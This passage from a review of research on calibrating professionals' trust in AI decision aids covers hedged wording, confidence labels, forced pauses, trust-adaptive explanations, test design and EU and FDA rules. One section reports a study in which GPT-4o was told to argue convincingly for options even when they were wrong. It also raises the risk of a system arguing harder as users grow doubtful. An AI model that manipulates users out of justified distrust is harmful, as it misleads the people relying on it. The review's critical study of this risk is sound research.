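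Years of experience made little difference among the dermatologists. The more experienced ones trusted and relied on the AI slightly less, but accuracy improved by about one point both for those with up to five years in the field and for those with more.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people recruited online judged loan or job applications. They looked at 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and its stated confidence was low. Compared with a summary of the model's general rules, an explanation of the individual case reduced over-reliance among people with a low "need for cognition" (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and increased it among people with a high one.

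People who enjoy thinking may find explanations more persuasive, but the evidence is weak. The interaction was only just significant (p = .041), and the text and the published regression both show a fall for people who scored low on this trait but differ on its size. The text gives a fall from 28% to 11%, while the regression implies one from about 81% to 62% in the hiring task.

Küper and colleagues found that need for cognition predicted neither trust nor reliance among dermatologists. This doesn't contradict Cau and Spano's findings, because the dermatologists saw no explanations and so had little to think about. Together, the two studies give designers no good reason to tailor a display to a professional's personality.

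Workload depends partly on how an explanation is presented. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners the same kind of diagnostic reasoning presented as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Flowcharts took the longest, at 106 seconds per case compared with 88 for tables, and the doctors found them the most demanding. They found decision trees the least demanding and trusted highlighted text the most. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but it was above 95% in all of them, so a better explanation could hardly have improved it.

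Busy clinicians may not read a demanding explanation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with physicians and pharmacists who skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or likely to delay a decision. In a related study of 41 practitioners, explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

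These findings fit the idea that time pressure discourages checking, but they don't isolate the effect of time pressure. The three-minute limit in Japan applied to every physician, and the general practitioners all had 90 seconds to read a case before the AI's advice appeared. A direct test would give some clinicians half as long as others, show both groups the same hedged and unhedged advice, and count how often each group accepted the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

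## Designing and testing an interface for calibrated trust

Designers have to choose wording and cut-offs now, although researchers have tested few of the options on professionals and hardly any over months of daily work. The experiments support six design principles, some much more strongly than others, and each has a drawback.

### Wording and labels that match measured accuracy

A tool's wording should match its measured confidence, with hedges on the kinds of output that are often wrong and plain statements elsewhere. Players in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues followed such hedges almost perfectly, which is good evidence that people can use them. There is much less evidence that real systems can produce them. In the puzzle game, a real model's hedges barely tracked its errors and did not help. Before showing hedges to anyone, a designer should therefore check on past cases that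 hedged outputs are wrong much more often than unhedged ones.

In the medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, the break-even point for first-person hedges was an AI accuracy of about 70%. If a tool hedges selectively, that threshold applies only to the accuracy of the hedged outputs. A tool that is right 95% of the time can still usefully hedge the few outputs on which it is right half the time. Selective hedging requires building a confidence estimate and keeping it accurate, and some users may prefer a tool that never expresses uncertainty.

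A "high confidence" label should have a stated precision, for example that at least 95% of the outputs carrying it are right. The designer would use past cases to find the confidence cut-off that achieves this, separately for each type of case and for dismissals and escalations, and show the precision beside the label. The same cut-off may not work elsewhere, because precision falls when real attacks are rarer.

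The arithmetic behind this principle is sound, and the chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey supports it, since people no longer checked everything once the red alarms were precise. But nobody appears to have tested whether users respond sensibly to a stated precision. A strict label also creates more work than a loose one, requiring 500 more checks per 1,000 outputs in the earlier example.

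### Evidence and past performance

Explanations should point to evidence that the user can check against a source the AI did not write. The maze and puzzle experiments support this fairly well, because explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance. However, the job-applicant and X-ray studies found that visible evidence can also make people accept an answer without checking it. A link that opens the employee's travel request is probably safer than a sentence saying that the request exists. The link takes engineering time to build and adds a few seconds to each alert, and it helps only if analysts open it.

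The evidence for showing the tool's record on similar cases is weaker. In the income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the benefit was small and could be due to chance, and an ordinary confidence score did at least as well. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested a related display, a chart of the AI's and the user's performance over time, on people choosing meals for diabetes. The abstract lists it among the features that significantly improved accuracy, but the results give p = 0.092, and only 18 people used it. A display of confidence levels, also used by 18 people, did better (p = 0.004).

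A track record requires known outcomes, which many organisations don't collect. It also has to show how many cases it covers.

### Descriptions where the advice may be biased

If a designer suspects that a model treats some groups unfairly and cannot fix it, the tool could describe what it found instead of telling the user what to do. In the crisis-call experiment by Adam and colleagues, descriptive flags kept decisions unbiased but also weakened the influence of the unbiased model.

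If a tool's advice is mostly good, describing the facts instead of telling users what to do could cause more wrong decisions than it prevents. Descriptive wording therefore suits decisions where bias is a serious risk and users can judge the facts without help.

### Auditing the labels after release

A label's precision can change when attackers change their methods, a hospital admits different patients or the supplier updates the model. Users are unlikely to notice, because they rarely learn about the wrong outputs they accepted. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of labelled outputs, including dismissals that nobody would otherwise reopen.

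Suppose a label is meant to have 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the outputs that carry it are correct. A team checks 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs each quarter and investigates the label if it finds 16 or more errors. If precision is still 95%, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 90%, the team has about an 86% chance of noticing. At ten minutes per check, each audit takes about 33 hours.

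The case for audits comes mostly from arithmetic and from experience with the sepsis model, which performed worse in hospitals than its supplier had reported. No experiment has compared teams with and without audits. An audit measures only the tool, so the team should separately track how often people accept right and wrong outputs.

### Forced pauses

Designers can also change when users see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

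Some versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately. In the others, participants had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Outcome | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

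The pauses reduced over-reliance by 16 points but did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so we can infer from the figures that when it was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a pause. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. When the AI was wrong, participants who had a pause still did much worse than those who had no AI.

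The three pauses did not differ significantly, so the study is not evidence that asking for a first answer works better than a delay. Asking for a first answer backfired in the later study by Spillner and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that such designs can worsen over-reliance or add to doctors' alert fatigue.

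Participants in the meal experiment also found the system more complex with a pause (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, pauses reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%, but these people also trusted and liked the system less. Among the other participants, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The falls of 20 and 13 points are not far apart, and a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ, so these results give weak support to Buçinca and colleagues' concern that pauses mainly help people who already do well.

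Pausing on every alert can take too much time. An average security centre receives 3,832 alerts a day, so a 30-second wait on each would add up to about 32 hours of waiting. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective pauses for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For a security tool, those might be alerts that could be serious but that the tool dismisses with low confidence.

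A well-chosen question may work better than a plain delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without measurably adding to mental effort, but users found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both sets of questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. An interface could ask analysts to identify the assumptions behind a recommendation to dismiss an alert, though nobody has tested this in security work.

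### Explanations that adapt to trust

A tool could also give different help to people who trust it too little than to people who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering school science questions and doctors choosing diagnoses. Each person made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned whether they and the AI were right, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

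When the doctors' first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

In one experiment, participants answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Each group had 30 people, and the figures cover only cases when a participant's trust was low or high and they had initially disagreed with the AI.

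| Outcome | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Experiments with a simulated AI gave similar results, including for doctors. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. Showing explanations selectively was more useful than showing them all the time, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy.

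The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the comparisons are less reliable than that suggests because they include only moments when trust was low or high. An explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI afterwards, so the groups' low-trust moments may have come from different kinds of people and questions. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

A working tool would need to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of each session, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. Asking users to rate their trust after every alert would be tiresome, and at work they often learn the correct answer too late to adjust their trust.

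There is also an ethical problem, because a workplace system that argues harder whenever a user becomes doubtful could talk people out of justified distrust. In the study, GPT-4o wrote the simulated AI's supporting explanations, and the researchers had told it to argue convincingly for an option even if it was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using their method to manipulate people and suggest telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

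### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

All of these designs assume that users will see some advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how advice affects people who should admit that they don't know the answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

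The researchers chose questions that their AI, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so any drop in "I don't know" answers could not result from sensibly relying on a good adviser. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

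| Experiment | How advice appeared | No AI | AI | No AI, with payments | AI, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payments, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

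Payments helped somewhat. In the third experiment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. In the fourth, where the advice always appeared, accuracy rose from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but saw no sign of this. People still declined far less often with AI than without it, even though answering was expensive. The rates in the fourth experiment imply that people lost an average of 6.5 cents per question with AI and less than 1 cent without it.

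The AI was nearly always wrong, which is an extreme case, and participants had no way to learn how bad it was. Nobody knows whether "I don't know" answers would fall as sharply with a mostly accurate tool, where a drop could be an improvement. But the results suggest that letting users decline to answer is not enough. Participants had to type that they didn't know or leave the box blank, so a visible button for passing an alert to a colleague might work better. Before showing its advice, a tool could also ask whether the analyst can decide alone. Neither idea has been tested in this setting.

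### Testing a change of wording or cut-off

Similar designs have helped in one experiment and failed in another, so a team should test a change on its own users before adopting it. The test has to show whether people accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones.

The team should start by collecting cases with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong. If a tool errs once in 100 outputs, an analyst would have to judge about 1,000 ordinary outputs to meet ten errors. Adding errors makes the test practical, but too many would teach users that the tool is worse than it is. Real errors from past work are best because users will meet the same kind. In a live security centre, testers can add simulated attacks with wrong recommendations to dismiss them. In a hospital, the test has to use past cases because nobody should give wrong advice about a current patient.

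The team then assigns people at random to the old or the new version, with the same cases in both. Showing each person both wordings would require fewer people, but it would hide any effect of one wording on how people treat the other, such as the extra caution about unhedged answers in the medical-question experiment. If the cut-off changes, the team should compare how often people accept the same outputs under both versions, including outputs that lose or gain the label.

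The team should report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. It should also separate early decisions from late ones, because people in the coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers were still learning to interpret the AI's confidence after dozens of trials. A test of 50 outputs can reveal early learning but not the habits that form over months, so the team should repeat it after release. Participants should get feedback about as often and as late as they would at work, because immediate feedback would make almost any label look easier to learn than it is.

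Before the test begins, the team needs to decide how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time in actual use, and accepting a wrong output does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the new version reduces acceptance of wrong outputs by 10 percentage points, it is worth adopting as long as acceptance of right outputs falls by less than about 10.5 points. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that limit drops to about half a point. When accepting wrong outputs is the more harmful mistake, as in the first case, the team might set the limit at five points to be safe. It should also agree to stop early if a planned check shows that the new version clearly increases acceptance of wrong outputs.

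### How many people a test needs

Suppose users now accept 60% of wrong outputs, and the team wants to detect a fall to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of independent decisions needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

These are decisions about wrong outputs only. They would be independent if 385 people each made one, but a test normally asks each person for several, and some people accept nearly everything. Ten decisions by the same person therefore carry less information than ten decisions by different people. The usual correction multiplies the number of decisions by

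1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.2, the test needs these numbers:

| Wrong outputs per person | Decisions per version | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 693 | 139 |
| 10 | 1,078 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,848 | 93 |
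| 40 | 3,388 | 85 |

Asking each person for more decisions soon stops helping. Even with unlimited decisions per person, the test would need 77 people per version. The number of people needed also depends heavily on ρ. With ten wrong outputs each, the test would need 56 people per version if ρ were 0.05 and 178 if ρ were 0.4, so the team should estimate ρ from a pilot study or earlier logs.

Each of the 108 people per version might judge 50 outputs, 10 wrong and 40 right. If people accept 90% of the right outputs under both versions, and ρ is again 0.2, the test has about an 83% chance of ruling out a fall of five percentage points in that rate, so it can also be used to check the harm limit.

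The analysis also has to account for each participant making several decisions. Buçinca and colleagues used a statistical model with a separate term for each participant. Srinivasan and Thomason used a clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling groups of related decisions. A team that treated 1,078 decisions as coming from 1,078 people would often mistake chance for an effect. The test also needs a good variety of wrong AI outputs, since a result from ten errors may not apply to others.

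Few organisations can spare 216 analysts for a test. With ten people per version and 40 wrong outputs each, the smallest fall the test could reliably detect is nearly 30 points. A small team could pool its results with other organisations. It could also have each analyst use both versions in separate periods, in random order, though habits from the first period may carry over into the second.

### What the rules and guidelines ask for

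The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, known as automation bias. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

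These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must support its development.

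The experiments support Article 14's aim better than its emphasis on awareness. Students who suspected that a chatbot was often wrong were still persuaded by it, and people who knew that an AI was overconfident became sceptical of its correct answers too. The right to override is necessary, but the film experiments show that people may rarely use such a freedom. Article 14 does not explicitly require providers to test how often users accept wrong outputs, but such a test could give them better evidence of effective oversight.

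The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools for health professionals fall outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA issued this version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January, which according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) had replaced the 2022 guidance. The guidance is not binding, although the law it interprets is.

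A tool must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so software that reads X-rays does not qualify. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision instead of directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the tool. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

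According to a summary by the CITI Program, which provides research training, the FDA recommends a plain-language explanation that includes the tool's intended users and patients, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation, known limitations, and any missing or unusual inputs. Tools for urgent decisions generally fail the test of independent review because clinicians don't have time to examine the reasons for a recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

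Independent review fits the evidence that explanations help when people can check them easily, and so does excluding urgent decisions, which leave little time for checking. But clinicians who can review the reasons may not do so. Validation results may not help them judge a particular case either. In the income-prediction experiment, telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them more likely to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong. A warning about missing inputs seems more promising because it shows doctors where their own knowledge might improve on the tool's output, but it needs a direct test.

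In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published the best-known design guidelines, a set of 18. They advise designers to make clear how well a system performs, explain why it did what it did, make its output easy to dismiss or correct, and tell users when it changes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite these guidelines in discussing how interface features affect reliance.

The experiments support the advice about performance figures if those figures distinguish one case from another, and the advice about explanations if users can check them. Telling users about changes seems especially important when a designer moves the cut-off for "high confidence", because the same label then means something different.
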